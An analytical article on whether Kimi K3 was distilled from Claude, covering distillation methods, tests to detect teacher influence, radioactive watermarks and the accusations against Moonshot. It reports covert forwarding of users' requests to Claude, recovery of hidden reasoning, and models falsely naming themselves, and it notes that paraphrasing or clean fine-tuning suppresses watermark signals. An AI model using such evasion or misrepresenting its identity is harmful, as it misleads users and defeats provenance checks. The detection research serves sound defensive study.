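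The same 17 billion tokens could not replace pre-training. Matching the effect of 2.5 times as much text as K2 used would take another 23 trillion ordinary tokens, so each of the 17 billion would have to be as useful as nearly 1,400 ordinary ones. Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain also comes from comparing pre-training loss, so fine-tuning on Claude's answers afterwards could not have produced it. Developers sometimes add such text during pre-training, but this amount would probably have little effect on average loss. Distillation is a much more plausible explanation for K3's scores on agent and coding benchmarks.

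The amount of useful training text could be well below these totals. Exchanges include the prompts, long agent sessions may repeat earlier text, and developers discard poor answers. Some requests may have been used only to clean or sort other data. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and Moonshot may also have used other companies' models.

### Does distillation still matter as reinforcement learning grows?

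Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important to final performance. In his account, developers use it mainly to start fine-tuning, especially in a field where their model has had little training. They then have to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning contributed a larger share of the total improvement before developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

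Reinforcement learning is also harder to outsource because the model has to learn from its own attempts. Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest rival models as graders during this stage, because it would cost too much and grading by another model is unreliable.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, supports this view. The author points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first showing it reasoning examples, which worked but was less efficient. A company without a teacher model could also sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those. The author thinks that varied training environments and reliable checks on answers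 are usually harder to obtain than starting data. American companies buy much of their starting data from human experts, and Chinese companies could do the same at greater cost.

Others put more weight on what distillation saves. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, argues that a developer can learn from a stronger model some of what it would otherwise have to discover at greater expense. It adds that even if distillation accounts for a small share of a Chinese model's total ability, it may account for a meaningful share of the model's lead over American open models. Epoch AI expects distillation to reduce the compute needed severalfold, though probably not by the factor of ten needed to close the gap between the smaller developers and the largest ones. Interconnects also calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, since a company that can't buy enough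 chips can still pay for API access.

The two sides mostly measure different things. Lambert focuses on how much of a finished model's performance comes from distilled data, while Epoch AI estimates how much more compute a developer would need without that data. Suppose distilled examples let reinforcement learning begin three months earlier, but a model trained without them eventually reaches nearly the same score. Distillation would then have saved three months of work while contributing little to the final score.

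The saving is more relevant to explaining capability per unit of compute. A several-fold saving would exceed the combined 1.45-fold gain from Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, although the saving is estimated from benchmark scores and the gain from loss. The estimate of the saving is also much less certain, because it rests on smaller models and on comparisons that changed several things at once.

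### Distilling a developer's own models

Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, so distillation doesn't have to involve a rival. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it associates an ordinary training method with the abuse of APIs.

K3 uses a different kind of internal distillation, in which the teachers are specialised versions of the same model. Training one model on many skills in turn tends to weaken some skills as others improve. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation to deal with this problem. The developer first trains a separate expert for each subject. The student then writes its own answers, and the expert for that subject gives its probability for each token the student wrote. In a common version of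 the method, the training signal for a token is:

A = ln(p_teacher / p_student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, A is 1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 2%, A is −2.3 and training makes it less likely. This method gives a signal for every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. According to Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen team used a similar method to train small Qwen3 models from a larger one and reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the GPU hours.

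Moonshot AI used this approach to merge the nine specialised versions of K3. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the other models trained this way. *DeepSeek-V4* describes merging more than ten experts by training the student to match their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the tokens it wrote.

The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so Claude could not have been a teacher at this stage if Moonshot had only its text. A developer could use another company's open model, but a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, students had difficulty reproducing a better teacher's predictions, and the students' loss rose. *MOPD* (2026) also reports that replacing a specialised mathematics teacher with the stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B lowered the student's AIME 2026 score from 65.3 to 51.6, and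 from 64.8 to 0.4 with another version of the loss. The researchers describe the replacement as stronger but different in its distribution of outputs, so a teacher's benchmark scores alone don't show how useful it will be.

Merging K3's own experts brings in no compute from outside Moonshot. Moonshot supplied the compute for the nine reinforcement-learning runs and for the merging, though the 6ND formula counts neither. But the experts also retain what they learned from fine-tuning examples. If those examples came from Claude, or from earlier Kimi models trained on Claude's answers, merging the experts would pass some of Claude's ability on to K3.

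## Tests that tell architectural gains from distillation

Evidence that a company distilled a rival's model does not show how much capability it gained by doing so. A few dozen examples can leave a detectable trace, so proof that a model learned from Claude's answers would not show that those answers supplied its coding ability. A sound ablation of a new attention layer also does not rule out distillation by the developer. Both models in an ablation train on the same data, so the effect of any text from a teacher model largely cancels out of the comparison.

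The available tests therefore differ in whether they measure the size of an effect or only detect that something is present.

| Test | What it measures | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new designs on identical data | Size of the architecture's effect | The developer, or outsiders at small scale |
| Architecture crossed with teacher data | Size of both effects and of their interaction | The developer, or outsiders at small scale |
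| Base model against post-trained model | Size of the gain after pre-training, whatever its cause | Anyone, if the developer releases both |
| Loss on new text | Size of the base model's lead, whatever its cause | Anyone with the weights |
| Shared errors | Presence of a resemblance | Anyone |
| Self-identification and style | Presence of a resemblance | Anyone |
| Teacher tracing | Presence of a teacher's influence | Anyone with the student's probabilities and the teacher's text |
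| Watermarks | Presence of a teacher's text | Usually only the teacher's developer |

### Training both designs on identical data

A developer can test an architecture directly by training the old and new designs on the same tokens with the same compute and comparing their held-out losses. If the architecture explains a claimed 2.5-fold gain, the old design should need about 2.5 times as much compute to match the new design's loss, even when the data contains no text generated by a teacher model. If the gain came from distillation or better data, the two losses should be much closer.

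The comparison can mislead if one design gets more tuning than the other. Suppose two designs are equally good, and random variation gives their losses a standard deviation of 0.26%, as in the reproducibility study of residual connections. A developer who trains the new design 20 times and reports the best run will get a loss about 0.5% below average by luck. With a scaling exponent of 0.057, that looks like a compute multiplier of 1.09.

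To avoid this, the developer can give each design the same number of trials and then retrain the best version of each with new random seeds. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tuned the learning rate in the same way for each design and fitted a smooth curve that gave the rate for every model size. Averaging over five runs of each design also reduces the random error in the multiplier from 6 or 7% to about 3%.

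### Crossing architecture with teacher data

An ablation measures only the architecture's effect. To measure the effect of distillation as well, researchers can train four models, one for each combination of old or new architecture with or without teacher data. They pre-train both designs on the same text and then fine-tune two copies of each, one on the teacher's answers to a set of prompts and the other on the same amount of text answering the same prompts from another source, such as human experts. Without that second set of answers, researchers could not separate the teacher's contribution from the benefit of extra training.

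The benchmark scores below are invented.

| | Without teacher data | With teacher data | Gain from teacher data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| New architecture | 44 | 60 | 16 |
| Gain from new architecture | 4 | 8 | |

The new architecture adds 4 points without teacher data and 8 points with it. The difference between these gains is the interaction:

Interaction = (60 − 52) − (44 − 40) = 4

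Of the 20-point gain, 4 points come from the architecture alone, 12 from the teacher data alone, and 4 appear only when the two are combined. This interaction could arise if the new design learned better from long reasoning traces. No calculation can assign those 4 points to one cause, so the architecture accounts for between 4 and 8 points. An interaction can also be negative if both changes fix the same weakness.

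Comparing an old model that had no teacher with a new one that did covers only two of the four combinations of design and teacher data, those scoring 40 and 60. Testing the other two would distinguish the explanations. If architecture accounted for the whole gain, the new design would score 60 even without teacher data. If distillation did, the old design would score 60 with teacher data.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a single gain, because its error combines the noise of four scores. If each score has an independent standard deviation of 1 point, the interaction's standard deviation is 2 points, so an estimate of 4 is only just distinguishable from zero. Averaging four runs of each combination would halve the error. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, since Boizard and colleagues found that small students gain less from reasoning traces.

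### When outsiders retrain a published design

Open weights let outsiders inspect a model's design, because the files contain every parameter matrix and the accompanying code shows how the layers use them. But outsiders can't recover the full training data from the weights. Training adjusts each parameter many times over trillions of tokens, and nobody knows how to reverse that process.

Outsiders can instead train a small version of the design on public data. Moonshot has made this easier for Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) by publishing its software, along with the base and fine-tuned versions of *Kimi Linear*.

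*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) tested published changes to the transformer in a shared codebase and found that many brought no improvement. It suggested that the gains reported earlier might depend on details of the original implementation or on the tasks chosen for the experiments.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2021 study's exercise at Tencent in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. The 2021 study tested more than 40 modifications in a model with about 220 million parameters. The Tencent team tested 19 mostly newer ones in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 23 billion tokens, and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. Each run took about 16 hours on eight chips, so a university could do a few. To measure noise, the team trained the baseline three times and found a standard deviation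 of 0.21 points.

Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven showed no clear difference. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false positive about 62% of the time. After the researchers corrected for this, only two improvements remained. One of these, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, which is a good reason to repeat ablations at several scales. The seven other promising designs trained at that size all beat the baseline, but their ranking changed.

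Attention Residuals (AttnRes) did badly in this study. The 1.2-billion-parameter model that used it averaged 42.2, compared with 48.3 for the baseline, and its loss was 13% higher. At 3 billion parameters, it was again more than 6 points behind. With an exponent of 0.057, a 13% higher loss means the baseline could match AttnRes with about an eighth of the compute.

That result is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's 25% gain, or with the lower losses that Luo and colleagues found in most of their tests. The implementation is a likely cause. Zhao and colleagues describe AttnRes as replacing the residual connection after attention, while Moonshot applies it to the feed-forward parts too. The Tencent team did not tune the training settings for each design, but Moonshot also found its gain without tuning them for AttnRes. AttnRes may be easy to get wrong, as Luo and colleagues' failed runs on web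 text also suggest. The Tencent study excluded linear attention, so it did not test KDA.

It also found that replacing softmax with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. An outside test of a new attention layer should therefore report both loss and benchmark scores.

### Tests on a finished model

Outsiders can check at which stage of training a finished model's lead appears, even though they can't afford to retrain a model of K3's size. If the lead comes from the architecture, the base model should already be ahead of comparable base models, whereas most of a lead that comes from fine-tuning on a teacher's answers should appear only after post-training.

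Suppose an older model scores 50 before post-training and 60 after it, while a newer one scores 52 and 75. Only 2 points of the newer model's 15-point lead were there before post-training. The other 13 could come from distillation or from the developer's own reinforcement learning. This comparison can also miss distillation, because some developers mix teacher-written text into the last part of pre-training, so the base model's score already includes the gain.

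Researchers can also measure a base model's loss on text that people wrote after its training data ends. A better architecture should lower the loss on all kinds of text, old and new. If the model's lead comes from test questions or similar documents in the training data, it should shrink on new text. If the lead comes from a teacher's answers, it should be largest on text that resembles an assistant's replies and small on, for example, recent court transcripts.

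Models with different tokenizers need a common unit for this comparison, because a longer token is harder to predict. The usual choice is bits per byte:

Bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token and an average of 4.0 bytes per token has a loss of 0.72 bits per byte. Another model with a loss of 2.2 nats per token and an average of 4.6 bytes per token has a loss of 0.69 bits per byte, so it predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

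Results on fresh text can mislead in two ways. AI models write some of the new text on the web, and a student of one of those models may predict that text unusually well. A model with a later cut-off may also score better because it knows more about recent events. The test works best on base models because post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text.

Comparing errors requires only the models' answers. Suppose a suspected student and its teacher get the same 150 multiple-choice questions wrong and choose the same wrong answer on 90 (60%). With three wrong options per question, random choice would produce 33% agreement, but even unrelated models tend to choose some of the same wrong answers, so a fair baseline comes from unrelated models of similar ability. If those match the teacher's wrong answers 55% of the time, the suspected student's extra 5 points are little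 more than one standard error.

Distillation should make a model resemble its teacher clearly more than control models do, while a better architecture should not. But models from different companies often behave alike. When Amplifying tested which technology vendors Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 recommend, all three chose Chinese domestic vendors less than 2% of the time in English and 20 to 31% in Chinese. Good control models are also hard to find, because they must not have learned from the same teacher.

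### Names and writing style

The simplest test of where a model's training data came from is to ask the model who it is, many times and in several languages, without giving it a name in its instructions. A model trained on unfiltered Claude answers may call itself Claude. The earlier Kimi K2.5 sometimes did, and Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* described this as a signal that it had trained on Anthropic's data.

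Wrong names are too common to support that conclusion on their own. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, found that about 60% of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. In a smaller survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 36 of 102 models named a different language model on at least one prompt.

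Claude also sometimes misidentifies itself. According to ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right name every time in English but only 67.3% of the time in simplified Chinese. Some users found that it called itself Qwen or DeepSeek. The company Kilo suggests that AI-related text in Chinese training data caused this, and argues that a real distillation fingerprint would probably appear consistently. That argument is doubtful, because a student model that learned from several sources could also answer differently in different languages.

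If a model often identifies itself by the same wrong name across many languages, and does so far more often than control models, that is better evidence of distillation than a single screenshot. A correct name proves little, because a developer can delete the teacher's name from the training text with a simple search.

Writing style is harder to remove. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that students keep some of their teachers' part-of-speech patterns, such as putting two adjectives before a noun. But teachers can be hard to tell apart from text alone. BERT, a standard language model used here as a classifier, scored only 0.35 to 0.55 across seven datasets.

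### Tracing the teacher

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers raises the probability that the student gives to text like the teacher's. Several tracing methods look for signs of this. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does so from the teacher's side. The method runs the suspect's text through the teacher and converts the probability p of each token into a score:

Score = ln(p / (1 − p))

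A probability of 90% gives a score of 2.2, and 60% gives 0.4. Unusually high scores suggest that the suspect learned the teacher's preferences. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't return.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, work from the student's side. They collect text from several candidate teachers and measure the loss of both the suspect and a reference model on it. The reference is usually an earlier version of the suspect. For each candidate teacher T:

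Score(T) = loss of reference on T's text − loss of suspect on T's text

Suppose the reference has a loss of 1.50 on teacher A's text and 1.20 on teacher B's, while the suspect has 1.10 and 1.05. B's text is easier for both models to predict, so the score subtracts the suspect's loss from the reference's. This gives 0.40 for A and 0.15 for B, which makes A the more likely teacher.

This method identified the true teacher from four candidates for all 19 students in the controlled experiments. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven real distilled models in the main test. Likelihood without the reference did not identify the true teacher for any student of two of the three teachers in the controlled experiments.

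Deciding whether any of the candidates taught the suspect model is harder, because one candidate always ranks first, even when none is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore required the top candidate to lead by more than a threshold, which they set using other models. When those models included other students of the same teacher, the method detected 13 of the 19 students: all 12 students of the two reasoning models, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't produce long reasoning traces. It made no false detections when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list. When they set the threshold without any students of that teacher, the method wrongly named another candidate in 5 of the 19 cases.

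The method also depends on access to the teacher's reasoning. With only R1's final answers, accuracy on the seven real models fell to zero, a serious limitation when developers hide the teacher's reasoning. Unusual instructions to the teacher also lowered accuracy, from 100% to 50% for one set of students. Showing the teacher examples of the student's writing raised it only to 75%.

Correctly matching a student to its teacher shows that the teacher had some influence, but not how much the student gained. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher of a 1.5-billion-parameter student after just 32 training examples. They also left five of their 24 distilled students out of the tests because distillation had not measurably improved them.

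*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) comes closer to measuring a teacher's contribution by tracing which steps of a student's reasoning resemble the teacher's. Its researchers say the method can partly estimate that contribution. But the share of steps that resemble the teacher's can't be converted into benchmark points gained from distillation, because the student might have solved the same problems without those steps.

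### Watermarks that survive training

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather in which "overcast" and "grey" fit equally well. A model normally uses a random number to choose between them, but a watermarked model uses a secret key and the few preceding words. Anyone with the key can then check whether a long text follows the pattern more often than chance would explain.

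Students can inherit this pattern, in which case researchers call the watermark "radioactive." In *TextSeal* (2026), the watermark transferred without noticeably changing how much the students learned. All the distilled students improved by 10 to 15% on school mathematics problems, whether or not the teacher's text had a watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained a student on 40,000 texts from each of two watermarked teachers. The detector flagged 79% and 81% of the students' texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students of unmarked teachers.

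The most detailed test comes from Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a paper from Meta. Their detector compares the suspect's text with teacher text generated under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. If the suspect learned from the watermarked text, the real key should match best:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 1,000

If the real key scores higher than every decoy, the p-value is 0.001. The researchers distilled 1,200 student models with 24 architectures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older method that counts favoured tokens found 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

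The next table shows how often the detector worked with the three-token watermark under various conditions. The false-positive rate was set at 1%, so chance would also give 1%.

| Condition | Students detected |
|---|---|
| At least 75% of the training examples have the watermark | Over 90% |
| At most 10% have it | About 1% |
| Student goes through further reinforcement learning | 93–100% |
| Student trains further on unmarked multilingual mathematics | 4% |
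| Student trains further on unmarked reasoning text | 1% |
| Student learned mathematics but the test uses programming prompts | 4% |

A negative result doesn't rule out distillation. A developer that mixes teacher text with other data, or continues fine-tuning on clean text, could pass the test without trying to evade it. Chang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the teacher's text before training also suppressed the signal in the student's answers, although a detector with access to the weights could still recover it. Anthropic expects its watermark to partly survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

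The false positive rate also varies between keys. At a nominal 5%, the typical key in Chang and colleagues' tests wrongly flagged 4.3% of clean models, but the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged about a quarter of them. A company should test its own key on unrelated models before it accuses anyone.

Watermarks can reveal a teacher model even when it only graded the student's answers. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), student models saw the teacher's scores but none of its text, yet they picked up a watermark that showed in both the form of their answers and their choice of solution methods. The watermark was still detectable after further training, though targeted removal weakened it more than further training did.

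Watermark evidence of distillation from Claude is only starting to become available. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 carry the watermark from the start, and the company plans to add it to older ones. K3 came out in July, so a search for this watermark can't settle whether it learned from Claude. The watermark is also sparse in code, where there are fewer equally good choices, and coding is one of the skills developers most want to distil.

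### AI text on the public web

The main innocent explanation for a match is that the suspect model learned from AI-generated text on the public web. People post conversations with Claude and ChatGPT, publish articles and code that these models wrote, and share datasets of the models' answers. A developer that collects web pages will pick up some of this text without querying the teacher. The resulting model may then use phrases the teacher often uses, repeat some of its mistakes or identify itself as the teacher.

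This kind of contamination can affect even a reference-based test. If the reference model was trained when the web contained little of the teacher's text, a newer version will predict that text better simply because its web data is more recent. One check is to compare the newer version with other developers' models that have similar cut-off dates. If those models have moved towards the same teacher by a similar amount, web data is enough to explain the change.

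The amount of teacher text also helps separate the two cases. Chang and colleagues' detector did no better than chance when 10% or less of the fine-tuning examples had the watermark, so thinly scattered web text would probably not trigger it. A strong watermark match is therefore harder to explain by contamination than an occasional wrong name is. The match would still not show who collected the text, because a developer could have downloaded a public dataset that someone else generated with the teacher.

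Evidence of who collected a teacher model's answers has to come from the teacher's developer. Rawat and colleagues note that AI companies mostly look for distillation in their own records, such as request data and linked internet addresses. Companies can use these records to link a large set of queries to a particular company, but not to determine whether that company trained a model on the answers or how much the model gained from them.

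## The evidence on whether Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude

Anthropic published findings about Moonshot from its own account records in February and September 2026. These findings are good evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale. The evidence that K3 was trained on those answers is weaker, and the evidence that they came from Claude Fable 5, as the White House claims, is weaker still.

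### Accusations and denials

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 launches, and a suspension follows |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 |
| 27 July | Moonshot releases K3's weights |
| September | Anthropic accuses Moonshot of passing customers' requests to Claude |

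In February, Anthropic said the three companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. K3 came out nearly five months later. Willison (2026) wrote on launch day, in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, that Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July.

Kratsios named both the student model and the teacher model, which Anthropic had not done. According to the Russian outlet The Insider, he cited US government information and said that Moonshot AI had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale while avoiding detection. He also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, then called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims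 of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Several AI researchers called the accusations political or reckless, and pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

Moonshot denied the accusations, according to Antena 3's Romanian version of a *CNN* story. Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin credited original architecture rather than distillation, and the company's announcement gave Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals a central place. The Chinese government had already dismissed similar American claims as groundless.

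All these parties have an interest in the outcome. Moonshot sells access to K3 and benefits if customers credit its research. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and supports export controls on chips. Anthropic argued in its February report that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, and that this strengthens the case for the controls. The US government was also considering restrictions on Chinese models. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an Axios report that the administration might ban the most advanced ones, published just before Kratsios made his accusation.

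Anthropic has faced complaints about its own training data, and in September 2025 it settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books (Fortune, 2026). The settlement is relevant to the fairness of Anthropic's complaint but not to its truth.

### What Anthropic's records establish

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. For Moonshot, it said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is specific and hard to explain if the users had no connection to the company. But only Anthropic holds the records, and it has not published them for outsiders to check.

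The September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes another 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot for the first time of secretly forwarding some Kimi users' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests, most of them to Claude Opus. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, found a way to recover Claude's normally hidden reasoning, and used it for training.

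If this is accurate, Moonshot got requests from real users and a strong model's full reasoning, both of which are useful for fine-tuning. At the 5,000 tokens per exchange assumed earlier, 23 million exchanges would total about 115 billion tokens. That is a lot for fine-tuning but less than 1% of the text used to pre-train K2.

Anthropic can directly observe requests to Claude, but not Moonshot's training runs. The September report names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as the models Alibaba allegedly distilled from Claude. For Moonshot, it refers only to "its models" and does not mention K3. Its count of 23 million exchanges runs from May to July, past K3's launch, so some of them could have helped only later models. The report also gives no dates for the ten days of forwarded requests.

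The September report accuses several of Moonshot's Chinese rivals too:

| Developer | Exchanges attributed | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

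These figures make distillation a poor explanation for K3's lead over other Chinese models. Alibaba allegedly collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot over the same months. Zhipu's daily average was close to Moonshot's, yet its GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 57 for K3. The number of exchanges only roughly indicates their value, because some companies used Claude to grade answers or clean data and may have used it more skilfully than others. But if most of the leading Chinese developers distilled Claude, K3's lead must also have other causes, such as its size, architecture or reinforcement learning.

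Distillation could still explain part of the gap between Chinese and American models. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation greatly improved reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It did not publish the experiments in the report, so outsiders can't tell whether the result applies to a model like K3.

### How often K3 called itself Claude

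Soon after the launch, users posted screenshots of K3 introducing itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then tested this more systematically. K3 reportedly called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers, or about 15%, while the Qwen and GPT models he used for comparison never did. The LessWrong post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* summarises his study and adds separate tests. The intervals below are calculated from the counts.

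| Test | Answers claiming to be Claude | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| K3, LessWrong post, 17 July | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| K3, Greenblatt | 7 of 48 | 7–27% |
| Qwen, Greenblatt | 0 of 48 | 0–7% |
| GPT, Greenblatt | 0 of 48 | 0–7% |
| K3, LessWrong post, 20 July | 0 of 40 | 0–9% |

If the answers were independent, a gap as large as 7 versus 0 out of 48 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But most of K3's claims in Greenblatt's study came from a single phrasing of the question, so the result is less certain than that figure suggests. The LessWrong researchers suspect that Moonshot changed how it served the model between 17 and 20 July, because the behaviour disappeared. Even if it did, removing an embarrassing answer is ordinary maintenance and doesn't show where the answer came from.

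The comparison with Qwen is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude on a much larger scale than Moonshot did, yet the Qwen model in Greenblatt's test never used Claude's name. If that model was one of the versions Anthropic lists, a developer can distil Claude heavily without the resulting model using Claude's name. If it was an older version, the result shows only that not every model trained on recent web text uses the name.

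*Who do LLMs self-identify as* found that the earlier Kimi models K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 also consistently identified themselves as Claude, unlike models that give a different wrong name each time. K2 came out about a year before Fable, so Fable can't have been the original source of this behavior. K3 may have inherited it from earlier Kimi models, because Moonshot fine-tuned K3 partly on tasks they had completed. This would still be distillation, but it wouldn't require any new requests to Claude.

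Greenblatt also wrote the opening words of K3's answers and let the model continue. K3 produced exact identifiers for Claude models, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which Claude models don't use for themselves. Developers use these identifiers to call Claude from software, so K3 may have been trained on records of those calls, which would be stronger evidence of distillation than a wrong name. But the identifiers also appear in public code and documentation, and the date in the example above is seven months before Fable's launch.

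Anthropic's September accusation also raises the possibility that Moonshot was already forwarding some requests to Claude in July, so a user who asked Kimi for its name could have received a truthful answer from Claude. Forwarding can't easily explain the identifiers, since Claude doesn't use them to describe itself. Researchers can rule out forwarding in their own tests by running K3's released weights on their own computers.

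### Does K3 behave like Claude?

The LessWrong post also reports a test of whether K3 had learned Claude's character as well as its name. The researchers told seven models that they were Claude and measured what changed. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers to 85% of politically sensitive questions about China, up from 17%, and used more of Claude's typical phrases. K3 accepted the name in only five of ten attempts, and its style hardly changed.

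K3's normal style doesn't closely match Claude's either. The researchers counted a few expressions and punctuation habits in answers to questions that tempted the models to lie:

| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to be direct with you" or similar | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

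K3 falls between the two American models on the first two measures and resembles GPT-5.2 on the third. It chose a deceptive answer in only about 1% of trials, and both American models were near zero, so its honesty is also consistent with either model. According to the post, Greenblatt found that K3 described its values much as Claude does, but its hidden reasoning looked more like that of OpenAI's models. In that reasoning, K3 also mentioned avoiding a claim to be from OpenAI three times as often as a claim to be from Anthropic.

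This is some evidence that K3 learned from several companies' models or from web text written by several models. It is only weak evidence against distillation from Claude, because the researchers chose the expressions by hand. They also compared K3 with Sonnet, while Anthropic says Moonshot mainly used Opus. Training on Claude's code and tool use could also improve K3's abilities without making its conversation sound like Claude's.

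Other users found more similarities. In thezvi's collection, the researcher Jan Betley reports that K3, like Claude, gives a lower probability that the AI bubble will burst when the question mentions investing in Anthropic. Another user thought that K3's reasoning, like Claude's, tends to end with decisions about formatting. Both observations are suggestive, but neither report in the collection compares enough unrelated models to show how unusual the similarity is. Claude's watermark can't settle the question either, because Anthropic began using it only after K3's launch.

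### The timing argument

Moonshot employee Randy Xian made the most popular argument against the White House's claim. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched two weeks later. Shen quotes him as saying K3 launched on 15 July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, gives the date as 16 July.

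Xian leaves out Fable's first release on 9 June. From that date, Moonshot had up to 37 days, minus the suspension. Xian also assumes that distilling Fable would mean training K3 from scratch, but a developer can train a model on a teacher's answers after it has finished pre-training.

The difference in computing time is large. Suppose Moonshot's chips sustained 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, its pre-training would have taken:

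9.7 × 10²⁴ / 2 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 4.9 million seconds, or 56 days

Fine-tuning on 17 billion tokens of Claude's answers would have taken:

1.1 × 10²² / 2 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5,500 seconds, or about an hour and a half

Collecting the answers would not have taken long either. At its average of 250,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected 3.75 million in 15 days, slightly more than the 3.4 million that Anthropic attributed to it in February. Cleaning the answers, testing the results and running reinforcement learning afterwards would take much longer than the fine-tuning. Fable could therefore have contributed to a late stage of K3's training, such as a final round of fine-tuning or the grading of answers, but could hardly have been the main source of K3's abilities.

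Anthropic's September report is a better reason to doubt the claim about Fable. Anthropic says that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. In the Moonshot case, the only model Anthropic names is Opus. The government may know about requests that Anthropic missed, perhaps made through resellers or other cloud services. But it has not published that information, so the public evidence for Claude Opus as a possible teacher is much stronger than the evidence for Fable.

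None of these objections apply to older Claude models. Moonshot had allegedly collected 3.4 million exchanges by February, which left plenty of time to use them in K3.

### How much of K3's ability could come from Claude?

Dean Ball, a former White House official who had recently joined OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. He found it about as good at agentic coding as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. His view is somewhat more credible because his employer competes with Moonshot and would benefit if people saw K3 as a copy. But he based it on limited use of the model and did not estimate how well K3 would have performed without distillation.

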